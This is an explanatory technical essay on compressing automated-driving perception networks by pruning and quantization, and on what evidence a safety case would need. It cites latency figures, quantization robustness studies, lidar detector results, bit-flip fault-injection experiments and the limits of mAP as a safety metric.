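# Can pruned and quantized networks be certified safe for automated-driving perception, and what evidence would a safety argument need?

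## Why driving networks are compressed, and what certifying one means

A perception network is a neural network that turns data from a vehicle's sensors, mostly cameras but often lidar and radar too, into a description of the road around the vehicle. From one camera image it may produce a box around each pedestrian and car, a class for each pixel (road, kerb, sky), the lane lines and an estimate of distance. Other software tracks these objects from image to image, predicts where they will go and plans the steering and braking. This software depends on the network's output, so if the network misses a pedestrian, the vehicle will not brake for that person unless a second sensor or a separate check catches the omission.

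Developers train these networks on servers with plentiful power and no deadlines, but a car has a small computer that must process each image by a deadline. Engineers therefore usually compress a trained network, making it smaller or faster, before putting it in a vehicle. They do this mainly by removing parts of the network (pruning) or by storing and computing its numbers in fewer bits (quantization). *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey from carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, gave limited hardware, inference time and energy as reasons for compression. It also warned that researchers had tried methods for keeping compressed networks robust mostly on image classification, and had not yet studied them on driving tasks such as object detection.

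Compression leaves the manufacturer with two networks. The original network is the trained one before compression, which developers have often studied for years. The deployed network is the exact compiled program, including its weights and number formats, that runs on the vehicle's chip. Only the deployed network is used on the road, so anyone who wants to show that it is safe enough to sell has to know how much of the evidence about the original still applies to it.

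### Time, memory and power in the car

A car keeps moving while its computer works. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), it travels 0.56 m in 40 milliseconds, the time between two images from a camera that takes 25 a second. If a car braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped just short of a pedestrian, starting to brake 0.56 m later means it hits the pedestrian at √(2 × 8 × 0.56) ≈ 3 m/s, or about 11 km/h.

| Delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
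|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 0.56 m | 1.4 m |
| 100 ms | 1.4 m | 3.6 m |
| 200 ms | 2.8 m | 7.2 m |
| 1.7 s | 24 m | 61 m |

The delay in the last row comes from *Trailblazer-F* (2026), which reports times for two large driving models on a vehicle-mounted NVIDIA Orin. They took 1.7 and 5.1 seconds per answer, and 0.9 and 3.7 seconds after acceleration. These models plan the driving as well as interpret the scene, so a pedestrian detector is far quicker, but the figures show roughly how far current research models are from what a car can run. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose vision-language models drove a real Toyota Corolla. With the fastest model, the car travelled a median of about 4 m between the last image the model received and the moment its command took effect.

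Driving can also break down suddenly as delay grows. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added artificial delay to networks that steer directly from images. With delays of up to 100 ms, the vehicle completed 92 to 100% of its routes. At 200 ms, it completed at most about 8%, and collision rates reached 83 to 100%. The sharp drop came near 150 ms for those networks on those routes, but there is no reason to expect the same threshold for another vehicle at another speed.

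Average delay is a poor guide here because a system with hard deadlines has to allow for the slowest run observed. *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) timed eleven models from a driving pipeline on the same input and found that perception took most of the time and that some runs were much slower than the rest. Frames per second can also mislead. *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (Baltieri and Peruzzi, 2026), a company laboratory's comparison of inference chips, measured one chip at 3,081 images a second with one stream of work and 18,485 with six, but each image still took 1.87 ms to pass through.

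Vehicle hardware also limits computation, memory and power. *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Orin, a high-end automotive computer, at 254 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with 32 GB of memory and 205 GB a second of memory bandwidth. The closely related Jetson AGX Orin runs on 15 to 60 watts, according to *EdgeReasoning* (2025), while the workstation card that Baltieri and Peruzzi used as their reference draws 230 watts. Many functions in production vehicles have much less computing power available. Traffic-sign recognition, for example, typically runs on a cheap chip behind the windscreen, such as the Mobileye EyeQ6 Lite with 5 trillion operations a second, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026).

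Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch numbers from memory, is an easily overlooked reason to compress a network. Suppose a network has 100 million weights of 32 bits each, or 400 MB, and the chip reads them afresh for every image. Eight cameras at 30 images a second would need 96 GB a second for the weights alone, nearly half of what the DRIVE AGX Orin offers. With 8-bit weights, they would need 24 GB a second.

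Compression can improve safety as well as cut costs, because a slightly less accurate answer that arrives in time can be safer than a more accurate one that arrives late. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) reports that quantization together with hardware acceleration made two research driving models 8.49 and 6.07 times faster, roughly halved their power consumption, and raised their driving scores by about 8%. The experiment does not separate the effect of fewer bits from that of better hardware use. A fair comparison is between the compressed network and what the car could otherwise run, which is seldom the original network at full speed.

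### Pruning

Most perception networks are convolutional. Each layer applies a set of filters to its input, and each filter produces one channel, a map of where in the image a certain pattern occurs. To prune such a network, engineers first score the importance of each weight or channel. The simplest score for a filter is its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. A filter with the weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.8; one with 0.03, −0.01 and 0.02 scores 0.06 and probably contributes little. Engineers can also use data to estimate how much the training error would rise without the filter.

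They then remove the lowest-ranked parts and retrain the rest, so that the remaining weights can compensate for some of the loss. Baltieri and Peruzzi recommend making small cuts and retraining after each, rather than making one large cut. The automotive pipeline in *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation with Optimized RetinaNet Architectures for Embedded Automotive Systems* (2026) cuts more aggressively, removing the lowest-scoring 40% of channels and then retraining for 15 epochs (passes through the training data). Removing a channel also removes the weights in the next layer that take it as input. If every layer loses 40% of its channels, a middle layer keeps 60% of its inputs and 60% of its outputs, and so about 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of its weights.

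Neither kind of score is closely related to safety risk. The L1 norm uses no images, and a data-based score averages over the training set, where ordinary scenes dominate. A channel that matters mainly for detecting a wheelchair user at dusk could therefore rank low on both. This is an inference from how the scores work, and only tests on such scenes can show whether pruning has harmed a given network in this way.

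Engineers can remove single weights (unstructured pruning) or whole channels and layers (structured pruning). Removing single weights usually reduces accuracy less, because engineers can pick the least useful weights anywhere in the network, but it often doesn't make the network faster. An ordinary graphics processor fetches and multiplies numbers in full blocks, and a zero in the block takes as long as any other number. To skip the zeros, the chip must store the position of every remaining weight and gather those weights from scattered places in memory. Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks*, note that storing the position of an 8-bit weight can take 16 bits or more. At 16 bits per position, a network that has lost half its weights needs 50% more storage than before. Removing 95% of the weights reduces storage to about 15% of the original,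 but the network may still run barely faster, or even slower.

The remedy from Mishra and colleagues at NVIDIA is a pattern built into the company's chips. In every group of four consecutive weights, at least two must be zero. Two bits are then enough to record the position of each remaining weight, and the chip can do up to twice as many multiplications in the same time. The speeds advertised on data sheets often assume this pattern. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists the small Jetson Orin Nano at 67 trillion operations a second for sparse networks and 33 trillion for dense ones.

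The case against unstructured pruning is stronger for graphics processors than for hardware in general. *Ten Lessons We Have Learned in the New "Sparseland"* (2023) argues that unstructured sparsity brings gains on ordinary processors and custom accelerators. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious, finding that gains from sparsity are hard to quantify in advance or guarantee on either ordinary or graphics processors. Structured pruning avoids the problem because it leaves a smaller, dense network that any chip can run faster.

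After pruning, engineers often train the small network to imitate the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. The small network learns from the large one's full output, including the scores for lower-ranked classes, but only on the images that the engineers show it.

### Quantization

Networks usually learn with floating-point numbers of 32 or 16 bits (FP32, FP16). Quantization replaces these with short integers, typically of 8 bits (INT8), which can take only 256 values. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, give the standard rule. A real number x becomes the integer

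q = clip(round(x/s) + z)

where s, the scale, is the size of one step, and z, the zero-point, is the integer that stands for zero. The clip operation forces the result into the range from 0 to 255. To get back to an approximate real number, one computes s × (q − z).

Suppose a layer's activations, the numbers it passes to the next layer, range from 0 to 6. The 256 integers have 255 steps between them, so the step size is s = 6/255 = 0.0235, and the zero point is z = 0. An activation of 1.3 gives 1.3/0.0235 = 55.25, which rounds to 55 and represents 1.294. The error is 0.006, and rounding error within this range never exceeds half a step, or 0.012. If an unusual image produces an activation of 7.2, the division gives 306, which is clipped to 255, and the next layer receives 6. The error is then 1.2, about 100 times the largest rounding error.

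A range from 0 to 12 would avoid clipping the 7.2, but it would double the step to 0.047. An activation of 0.02, which the narrower range represents as 0.0235, would then round to zero. Widening the range reduces clipping errors on large values but increases rounding errors on small ones.

Engineers make this choice through range calibration. They run sample images through the network, record each layer's activations and use them to set the range. *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation with Optimized RetinaNet Architectures for Embedded Automotive Systems* uses 512 training images for this. Some methods keep the full observed range, while others cut off a small share of extreme values. In *Optimization of DNN-based HSI Segmentation FPGA-based SoC for ADS* (2025), the chosen range represents 99.95% of the data correctly. In a layer with a million activations, that leaves about 500 outside the range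 for an average image, but the procedure doesn't ensure that they are spread evenly across images. If the sample images were all taken on sunny afternoons, the ranges will be fitted to those conditions. Baltieri and Peruzzi say a poor calibration choice can reduce accuracy by up to 10%, and they know of no method that is best for every network.

According to Nagel and colleagues, moving from 32 to 8 bits cuts memory to a quarter and the computational load of matrix multiplication to a sixteenth. The number of operations stays the same, though, so *Optimization of DNN-based HSI Segmentation FPGA-based SoC for ADS* also prunes its network after quantizing it.

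A network can be quantized after training or during it. Post-training quantization converts a finished network using sample images but no further training. Nagel and colleagues consider it sufficient for 8 bits in most cases, with accuracy close to that of the floating-point network. Quantization-aware training imitates rounding and clipping during training so that the weights can adapt. It takes more work, requires labelled data, and is useful mainly below 8 bits. It also changes what the network has learned, so a reviewer of the safety argument cannot treat the result as the old network with rounded numbers.

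### From the compressed network to the chip

A compiler must translate a compressed network into a program for the target chip before the chip can execute it, and this changes the calculation again. The compiler merges neighbouring layers into one operation, picks one of several routines for each operation and may decide which number format each layer uses. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) cautions that, for this reason, the number of operations is a poor guide to the delay on the finished system.

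Baltieri and Peruzzi tried to compile the same twelve networks for several chips. MobileNetV3-Small, a compact image network, ran on the EdgeCortix Sakura II but failed to compile on the Hailo-8 and the Axelera Metis, so a developer using either of those chips would have had to change the network. On an NVIDIA card, one INT8 setting left 96.5% of a small vision transformer's operations in FP32, and the delay rose from 0.48 to 1.09 ms. Identifying a deployed network therefore requires the compiler, its settings and the chip, in addition to a label such as "INT8 version".

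In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) tested a small driving policy after each stage of compression. The policy is a network that turns a description of the road into speed and steering. They left the perception networks unchanged and ran the policy on five simulated tasks, from plain lane-following to stop signs with pedestrians crossing. Structured pruning cut the policy from 73,986 weights to 6,210, and it failed all five tasks. After distillation on examples from all five, it passed them all again. Converting the distilled policy to INT8 made it fail some of the tasks in which the vehicle must stop and set off again, whereas converting it to FP16 caused no failures. The unpruned policy still passed all five tasks after conversion to INT8.

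This was a tiny network in a toy vehicle with a top speed of 0.4 m/s, so the numbers can't safely be applied to a camera detector. The failure is still a reason to distrust converted networks. The policy passed every test after distillation but failed to drive after the next conversion. Its actions stayed numerically close to the reference even then, so comparing outputs alone would have missed the failure.

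Average scores can also hide new errors in a detector, meaning cases that the original network gets right and the deployed network gets wrong. Suppose both networks miss 50 of 1,000 pedestrians in a test. The totals agree, but 20 of the deployed network's misses may be people whom the original found. If those 20 are scattered at random, the risk may be much the same as before, but if they are all children near parked cars, the risk has grown and the total doesn't show it.

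### What a safety case is

No single test can establish that a vehicle is safe, so engineers assemble a safety case, which is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. For automated driving, that context includes the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to work.

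The top-level claim in a safety case might be that the vehicle avoids collisions with pedestrians on city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and in light rain, as reliably as a stated target requires. Narrower claims supporting it might be that the detector finds pedestrians early enough for the vehicle to brake, that it delivers its output within a fixed time, and that the system detects when this output becomes untrustworthy. Test results, proofs and analyses are the evidence. The argument is the reasoning for why this evidence is sufficient, and much of the dispute over any safety case is about the argument. A thousand test images may be excellent evidence but support the claim about finding pedestrians only if there is reason to think the images resemble the streets where the vehicle will drive. If the network has been compressed, developers must also explain why results from before compression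 still apply, or repeat the tests.

The claim that "something notices" usually rests on a runtime monitor, a separate check that watches the network in use and triggers a safe reaction when its output should not be trusted. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple conventional monitor for a network that estimates a battery's charge. The monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block the estimate before the battery overheats. The safety argument needs little evidence about the network itself if the monitor catches every dangerous failure, but more if it catches only some. Pedestrian detection is harder to monitor because no simple measurement like voltage can show whether someone is standing in the road.

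### The three ISO documents

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) shape such arguments for road vehicles. None of them is itself a law.

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It applies to both programming mistakes and memory faults that flip a bit in a stored weight.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. It deals with systems that have no fault but still perform too poorly for the situation because of a technical limit or a gap in the specification. In a typical example, the camera works and the network executes correctly, but the system misses a pedestrian in dark clothing.

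ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which has less standing than a full standard, and is meant to be used with the other two. Skoglund and colleagues explain that the trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while conventional parts around it, such as software that prepares the sensor data, stay under ISO 26262.

Compression can cause both faults and insufficient performance, and a driver could not tell which had occurred. A wrong integer produced by a compiler bug looks like a fault. If the network misses a cyclist because the calibration range was too narrow for low sun, that looks like insufficient performance, because every component did what its designers specified.

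### Two meanings of "certified", and who decides

In machine learning, a network has "certified robustness" if there is a mathematical proof that its output cannot change within a stated set of input changes. The proof might show that changing any of the pixels in a given image by up to two brightness levels out of 255 cannot turn "pedestrian" into "background". It holds without exception inside that set, but it doesn't cover other changes, such as fog, or show that the network detected the pedestrian in the first place. It also applies only to one particular calculation, so it must be checked again if the weights or the rounding change.

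In vehicle regulation, certification is a decision by an authority or an assessor that a vehicle, or a system in it, meets stated requirements. Those requirements may not mention neural networks. A proof of robustness can be evidence for the decision but cannot replace it, and an authority may well approve a vehicle whose networks come with no proof. Calling a pruned detector "certified" could therefore mean either that its robustness has been proved or that it has been approved, and readers can easily mistake the weaker claim for the stronger.

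Who makes the decision depends on the country. The European Union, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority examines a type of vehicle or system, usually with the help of a test laboratory, and approves it before the manufacturer may sell it. The manufacturer must then build every car to match the approved type. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles in advance, but it tests samples, investigates defects and can order a recall. A European authority can therefore demand evidence about a compressed network before the first sale, while NHTSA may not see that evidence until after a crash.

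Under either system, the decision is about a vehicle, whereas most compression research is about a network, often one that has run only on a laboratory computer. Because of this gap, we need to ask which safety claim each experiment, proof or document would support, and whether it would support that claim for the original network or the deployed one.

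## An 8-bit object detector in noise, blur and hardware faults

Developers who convert a detector to 8 bits normally test it on clear photographs. On the road, the detector also receives grainy images at night and blurred ones through a dirty lens, and occasionally a bit flips in memory. A safety argument depends on the deployed network finding people in those conditions too. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) studies how image quality affects YOLO12, a family of general-purpose object detectors in five sizes, from nano to extra-large.

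The study tested each size of the detector in four number formats. TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler for trained networks, produced the FP32, FP16 and "static" INT8 versions, where "static" means that calibration fixes the activation ranges before the network is used. The fourth version, "dynamic" UINT8, ran in a different program, ONNX Runtime, and needed no calibration images. All tests ran on an RTX 2070, a consumer graphics card, and used COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs.

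The score is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, the calculation ranks the detector's boxes by confidence and, moving down the list, records the share of boxes so far that are correct (precision) and the share of real objects they cover (recall). Average precision summarizes the resulting precision-recall curve as a number between 0 and 1. The study's mAP is the average of these numbers across all classes and ten minimum overlaps between a predicted box and the true one, from 50% to 95%.

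### Clean images and speed

FP16 barely changed accuracy on clean images. The nano model scored 0.4047 in FP32 and 0.4044 in FP16. Static INT8 lowered the nano model's score to 0.3325, a loss of 0.072 (18%), and the extra-large model's score from 0.5514 to 0.5202, a loss of 0.031 (6%). Nagel and colleagues consider conversion after training good enough for 8 bits in most cases. The nano model is evidently an exception, which matters because small models are the ones that fit on cheap chips.

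The noise columns below convert the study's relative losses into absolute scores.

| Size | Clean, FP32 | Clean, INT8 | Medium noise, FP32 | Medium noise, INT8 | FP16 time | INT8 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.405 | 0.333 | 0.165 | 0.131 | 2.2 ms | 2.6 ms |
| Small | 0.476 | 0.411 | 0.252 | 0.215 | 3.5 ms | 4.0 ms |
| Medium | 0.523 | 0.485 | 0.357 | 0.310 | 6.3 ms | 6.9 ms |
| Large | 0.535 | 0.508 | 0.376 | 0.356 | 10.2 ms | 11.5 ms |
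| Extra-large | 0.551 | 0.520 | 0.401 | 0.340 | 18.2 ms | 18.4 ms |

Karimov and colleagues write that static INT8 reduced latency the most, but in their own measurements FP16 was faster at every size. INT8 was also less accurate, so its only advantage over FP16 on this card was a smaller memory footprint. The order could reverse on another chip, since many automotive chips run fastest with 8-bit integers.

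Even on automotive-class hardware, INT8 is not always faster than FP16. In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) timed 26 crowd-counting networks on a Jetson Orin NX, each prepared for four sets of images. INT8 was slower than FP16 in 17 of the 104 comparisons. The slowdowns were associated with extra layers that the compiler inserts to convert between number formats, but the experiment did not isolate these layers as the cause.

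The YOLO12 study's dynamic 8-bit results are suspicious. Their accuracy matches FP32 to the fourth decimal at all five sizes, and their losses under the listed degradations match as well. Rounding the weights to 256 values should change at least a few detections. Even FP16, a much smaller change, shifts the fourth decimal at four of the five sizes. The conversion may have left most layers untouched, or the accuracy test may have loaded the wrong file, but the published numbers aren't enough to determine the cause. These results are therefore poor evidence that 8-bit quantization can preserve accuracy.

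### Noise, blur and the choice of calibration images

Karimov and colleagues then degraded the test images in six ways: two strengths of Gaussian noise (random changes to each pixel's brightness), two strengths of blur, low contrast, and heavy JPEG compression. Medium noise had a standard deviation of 35 to 55 brightness levels out of 255. For a seventh test set, they applied one of the six at random to half of the images.

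The study reports each loss relative to the network's own clean score, which can make comparisons between formats misleading. Under medium noise, the extra-large model lost 27.2% in FP32 and 34.7% in INT8. In absolute terms, FP32 scored 0.5514 × (1 − 0.272) = 0.401 and INT8 scored 0.5202 × (1 − 0.347) = 0.340, so the gap between them doubled from 0.031 to 0.062. For the nano model, the absolute gap shrank from 0.072 to 0.034 because both versions lost about 60% of their accuracy.

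The extra-large INT8 model scores higher than the large one on clean images but lower in noise (0.340 against 0.356). A developer who chose between them by clean score would pick the worse one for a noisy camera. Hasan and Peng found the same problem in crowd counting, where, on three of their four datasets, the network with the lowest error on clean images did not have the lowest error on degraded images.

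Neither format was consistently more robust to blur. The medium-sized model lost 11.0% in INT8 and 12.3% in FP32, though its INT8 score was still lower, at 0.432 against 0.458. The extra-large model lost more in INT8 than in FP32. Light blur, low contrast and JPEG compression typically lowered any version's score by less than 2%.

Range calibration could explain the losses in noise, because noise may push activations outside the ranges set on clean images. To test a remedy, Karimov and colleagues made a second set of static INT8 networks, replacing the 1,000 clean calibration images with 1,000 of which half were degraded. This made almost no difference for the nano and small models.

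Mixed calibration improved the extra-large model's score in only one of the four listed tests, medium noise, where it rose from 0.340 to 0.362, still below FP32. In the other three, the model scored the same with and without mixed calibration, at 0.442 under medium blur, 0.455 under low noise and 0.480 on the set with random degradations. Its relative losses were smaller in all four tests, mostly because the study measures loss from each version's clean score, which mixed calibration lowered from 0.520 to 0.503. Under low noise, mixed calibration raised the large model's score by 0.028 and lowered the medium model's by 0.023. The study gives one value per setting, with no repeated calibrations, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

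*CrowdCC* is a useful check because it is much larger, with 23 kinds of corruption at three strengths. Moving from FP32 to FP16 changed the relative loss by a median of 0.04 percentage points, and moving to INT8 changed it by 1.91. INT8 made the networks less sensitive to corruption in 60 comparisons and more sensitive in 44. *CrowdCC* covers crowd counting rather than driving, but both studies are evidence against any general rule about whether 8-bit networks are more fragile. A developer therefore has to test each network on degraded images, after compiling it for the chip it will run on.

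### An attempted repair

If a converted network loses robustness, engineers could retrain it, or leave it unchanged and add a small correction. Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, tried adding a correction to image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture without locating it. They stored each weight in 4 bits, froze the network and attached a small trainable adapter alongside the final layer. The adapter takes the features that enter this layer and computes an adjustment to each class score. They trained the adapter for a few minutes, using only uncorrupted images.

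On clean ImageNet photographs, 4-bit conversion lowered the accuracy of the classifier DeiT-Small from 79.85% to 78.94%. With severely reduced contrast, conversion lowered accuracy from 39.46% to 33.84%, and the adapter raised it to 36.52%, recovering just under half of the loss. With severe Gaussian noise, conversion reduced accuracy by 4.30 percentage points, of which the adapter recovered 0.42. The adapter therefore helped least with noise, which was also the worst condition for the INT8 detectors. At 2 bits, accuracy on clean images fell to 4.61%, and the adapter could not restore it.

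The ResNet-50 result casts doubt on the explanation. Under one type of noise, conversion lowered the accuracy of this older convolutional classifier by only 0.15 points. Its file shrank by just 7%, so very little of it can have become 4-bit. The adapter still raised its accuracy from 19.68% to 27.04%, well above the FP32 original. With almost no quantization loss to repair, the adapter must have improved the classifier in some other way. Fitting the same adapter to the FP32 network would separate the two effects.

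Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues suggest sending adapters to robots in the field as updates of a few kilobytes. In a car, each update would change the deployed network, so the manufacturer would have to test it again.

### Lidar and camera detectors on driving data

COCO and ImageNet contain few scenes like those in front of a car. *Mixed Precision PointPillars for Efficient 3D Object Detection with TensorRT* (Fuengfusin, Yoneda and Suganuma, 2026) uses KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car in traffic. Its network, PointPillars, groups lidar points into vertical columns and treats the result much like an image. The table shows the network's average precision at KITTI's moderate difficulty level, on a scale from 0 to 100, and its running time on a Jetson Orin.

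| Version | Cars | Cyclists | Pedestrians | mAP | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 78.49 | 64.89 | 50.55 | 64.64 | 32.9 ms |
| FP16 | 78.49 | 64.71 | 50.53 | 64.58 | 18.3 ms |
| INT8, converted after training | 37.00 | 0.64 | 1.71 | 13.12 | 14.8 ms |
| INT8, quantization-aware training | 72.32 | 56.82 | 45.58 | 58.24 | 14.8 ms |
| The same, one layer in FP16 | 75.51 | 59.74 | 48.97 | 61.40 | 14.3 ms |
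| The same, three layers in FP16 | 78.58 | 64.01 | 50.83 | 64.47 | 18.4 ms |

Plain conversion to 8 bits made this detector useless for detecting road users other than people in cars. Quantization-aware training recovered 45 of the 51.5 points of mAP lost, and keeping the three most sensitive layers in FP16 recovered nearly all the rest. These results are the best available evidence that losses like those in the YOLO12 study, which covered only conversion after training, can be largely recovered.

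However, on the Jetson Orin, the version with three FP16 layers was no faster than running everything in FP16, which needs no retraining and scored slightly higher. The version with one FP16 layer saved 4 ms but lost 5 points on cyclists. At 50 km/h a car travels about 6 cm in 4 ms, so that loss is hard to justify on braking distance alone, though a developer might still want the time because other networks share the chip. Fuengfusin and colleagues tested only KITTI's ordinary recordings, so it is also unknown whether quantization-aware training would help in noise.

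With the first layer kept in FP32, the study found that calibrating on 4 lidar frames gave an mAP almost 24 points higher than calibrating on 4,096. The method sets each range to cover the largest value in the calibration data, so more frames mean wider ranges and coarser steps, which hurt this network more than clipping does. A manufacturer therefore can't defend a calibration set just by saying that it is large and representative, because the method that turns the data into ranges matters just as much.

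Fuengfusin and colleagues found that using fewer frames helped with KITTI's easy, moderate and hard objects, and concluded that the approach stays robust in high-risk scenarios. That conclusion is too strong, because KITTI's levels grade objects by size and by how much of them is hidden or cut off, and four random frames may well contain no wheelchair, heavy rain or overturned lorry.

Camera networks can also show large losses. *FQ-PETR* (2025) studies detectors that combine several cameras into one three-dimensional picture, tested on the driving dataset nuScenes. With standard 8-bit conversion, the original design lost up to 11.97% in mAP. Redesigning the component that encodes where in space each part of an image lies cut the loss to 1.42%. The calibration set was again small, with 32 randomly selected training images.

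### When a bit flips

The results so far assume that the chip computes what the compiler specified. Cosmic neutrons, traces of radioactivity in the chip's materials and low operating voltage can flip a stored bit, and the damage depends heavily on the number format.

An FP32 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its magnitude and 23 bits for its digits. According to *RangeGuard* (2026), flipping exponent bit p, counted from zero, multiplies or divides the value by 2 to the power 2ᵖ. For the top exponent bit, p = 7, the factor is 2¹²⁸, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

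An INT8 weight has no exponent, so a single bit flip can change it by at most 128 quantization steps, the value of its top bit. If a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, one step is about 0.004 and the worst flip shifts a weight by about 0.5. That is a large error for one weight among thousands, but it is still about the size of the layer's largest weights.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, tested how bit flips affect a network that assigns each pixel of a road scene to one of six classes. They compared the original network, which had 31 million parameters, with a pruned version that had 0.31 million, and ran both in FP32 and INT8. Pruning and quantization together cut the network from 119 MB to 0.31 MB and hardly changed its accuracy on the test images. The researchers then flipped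 one bit at a time and recorded the share of pixels that changed class on ten test images.

In FP32, flips in the top exponent bit caused most of the damage. In many parameters that rescale a whole channel, such a flip produced "not a number", the marker for an undefined result, which then spread to the entire output. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) reports that flips among the 23 digit bits caused a negligible number of errors in similar networks.

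In INT8, bit flips in the weights hardly mattered outside the first layer, but flips in the biases could have large effects. A bias is a constant that a layer adds to each channel, and the usual conversion stores it as a 32-bit integer. The last layer has six biases, one for each class. A flip in one of their upper bits changed the class of about 37% of pixels, and a flip in the sign bit changed 88%. So a single fault can still ruin the output of an 8-bit network. But biases make up so little of the network that a manufacturer could keep spare copies and compare them with little overhead.

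The limit of 128 steps does not apply inside the arithmetic either. Graphics processors add up INT8 products in 32-bit integers, and *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) notes that one flipped bit can change such a sum by up to 2³¹. If the next operation converts the sum back to 8 bits, clipping keeps the result within the 8-bit range. That conversion uses the layer's scale, which affects every output of the layer. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues left the scales out of their experiment because there are so few of them.

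Each flip did more harm to the pruned network, which had few irrelevant weights left, but that network is also about 100 times smaller, so radiation should cause fewer flips in it. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues estimate 5 flips an hour for the unpruned INT8 network and 0.05 for the pruned one. Both figures appear to be a million times too high. They are based on a rate of 20 FIT per megabit, and one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. The unpruned INT8 network occupies about 238 megabits, which gives 4,750 flips in a billion hours, or one in 24 years of continuous running. A million cars driving at the same time would together have about five flips an hour. Correcting the error doesn't change the ratio of 100 between the two networks, so pruning lowers the total risk from such flips unless the average flip does more than 100 times as much harm.

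It is less clear whether single bit flips are the right faults to test. Error-correcting memory typically repairs one flipped bit per word, which leaves double flips and faults in the arithmetic. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) examined corrupted results from graphics processors and found that most had several wrong bits, with exponent bits the least affected. This suggests that FP32 is less vulnerable than the single-flip experiments imply. Munir (2026), in *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, introduced errors into the weights of YOLOP, a network that finds vehicles, drivable road and lane lines in one pass. Errors along a whole row of weights, or scattered around a point, did much more harm than errors in one place, and the lane-line output was the most sensitive.

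All of these campaigns rely on sampling because, as *TreeFI* (2026) explains, trying every bit with every input is impractical. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues chose their sample size with a standard formula,

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²p(1 − p)))

where N is the number of possible faults, e the margin of error, t = 1.96 for 95% confidence and p the assumed share of harmful faults. With e = 0.025 and p = 0.5, n levels off at 1,537 however large the layer, and they injected 1,550 faults into each group of parameters.

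Random bit flips give a decent estimate of the average failure rate but can easily miss rare, dangerous bits. If 1,550 random flips in a layer cause no failures, the share of harmful bits could still be as high as 3/1,550, or about 0.2%, at 95% confidence. In a layer with a million 8-bit weights, that allows some 15,000 harmful bits. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in simulated drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Randomly chosen flips caused no accidents, but flips found by a targeted search often did, particularly when they occurred at a dangerous moment, such as when the car was close behind another. An assessor should therefore ask for a search for the most harmful bits as well as a random sample.

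### What mAP does not tell an assessor

The evidence above for the detectors is almost entirely mAP scores. Researchers designed mAP to rank detectors, and its averaging hides most of the factors that determine whether a car hits someone.

mAP gives every class the same weight. COCO has 80 classes, including people and toothbrushes. If a detector's average precision for people fell from 0.60 to 0.30 and nothing else changed, mAP would drop by 0.30/80, or about 0.004. INT8 lowered the medium-sized YOLO12's mAP by ten times as much. Even with three classes, a drop in one may not show in the average. When Fuengfusin and colleagues moved a second layer of their converted lidar network to FP16, without retraining, mAP rose from 61.36 to 62.21 while the score for cyclists fell from 61.46 to 60.88.

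The mAP also combines missed objects with false alarms and sums over all confidence levels, whereas a car uses one fixed confidence threshold and ignores any box below it. If conversion to INT8 slightly lowers the confidence of correct detections, their ranking and the mAP may barely change, yet more pedestrians fall below the threshold. Misses and false alarms should be measured separately because a miss is usually more dangerous. For the four networks in *CrowdCC* that mark each person's position, corruption reduced recall by 0.052 on average and precision by 0.013, so the added errors were mostly missed people.

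The calculation does not include distance, so a missed pedestrian counts the same at 80 m as at 15 m. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 12 m to stop. If the detector misses a pedestrian at 80 m, it has dozens more images in which to detect them before the car must brake. At 15 m, it has only about five, at 25 images a second, because the car must start braking within 3 m. An assessor would need recall by distance, at the threshold the car will use, and separately for pedestrians, cyclists and other road users.

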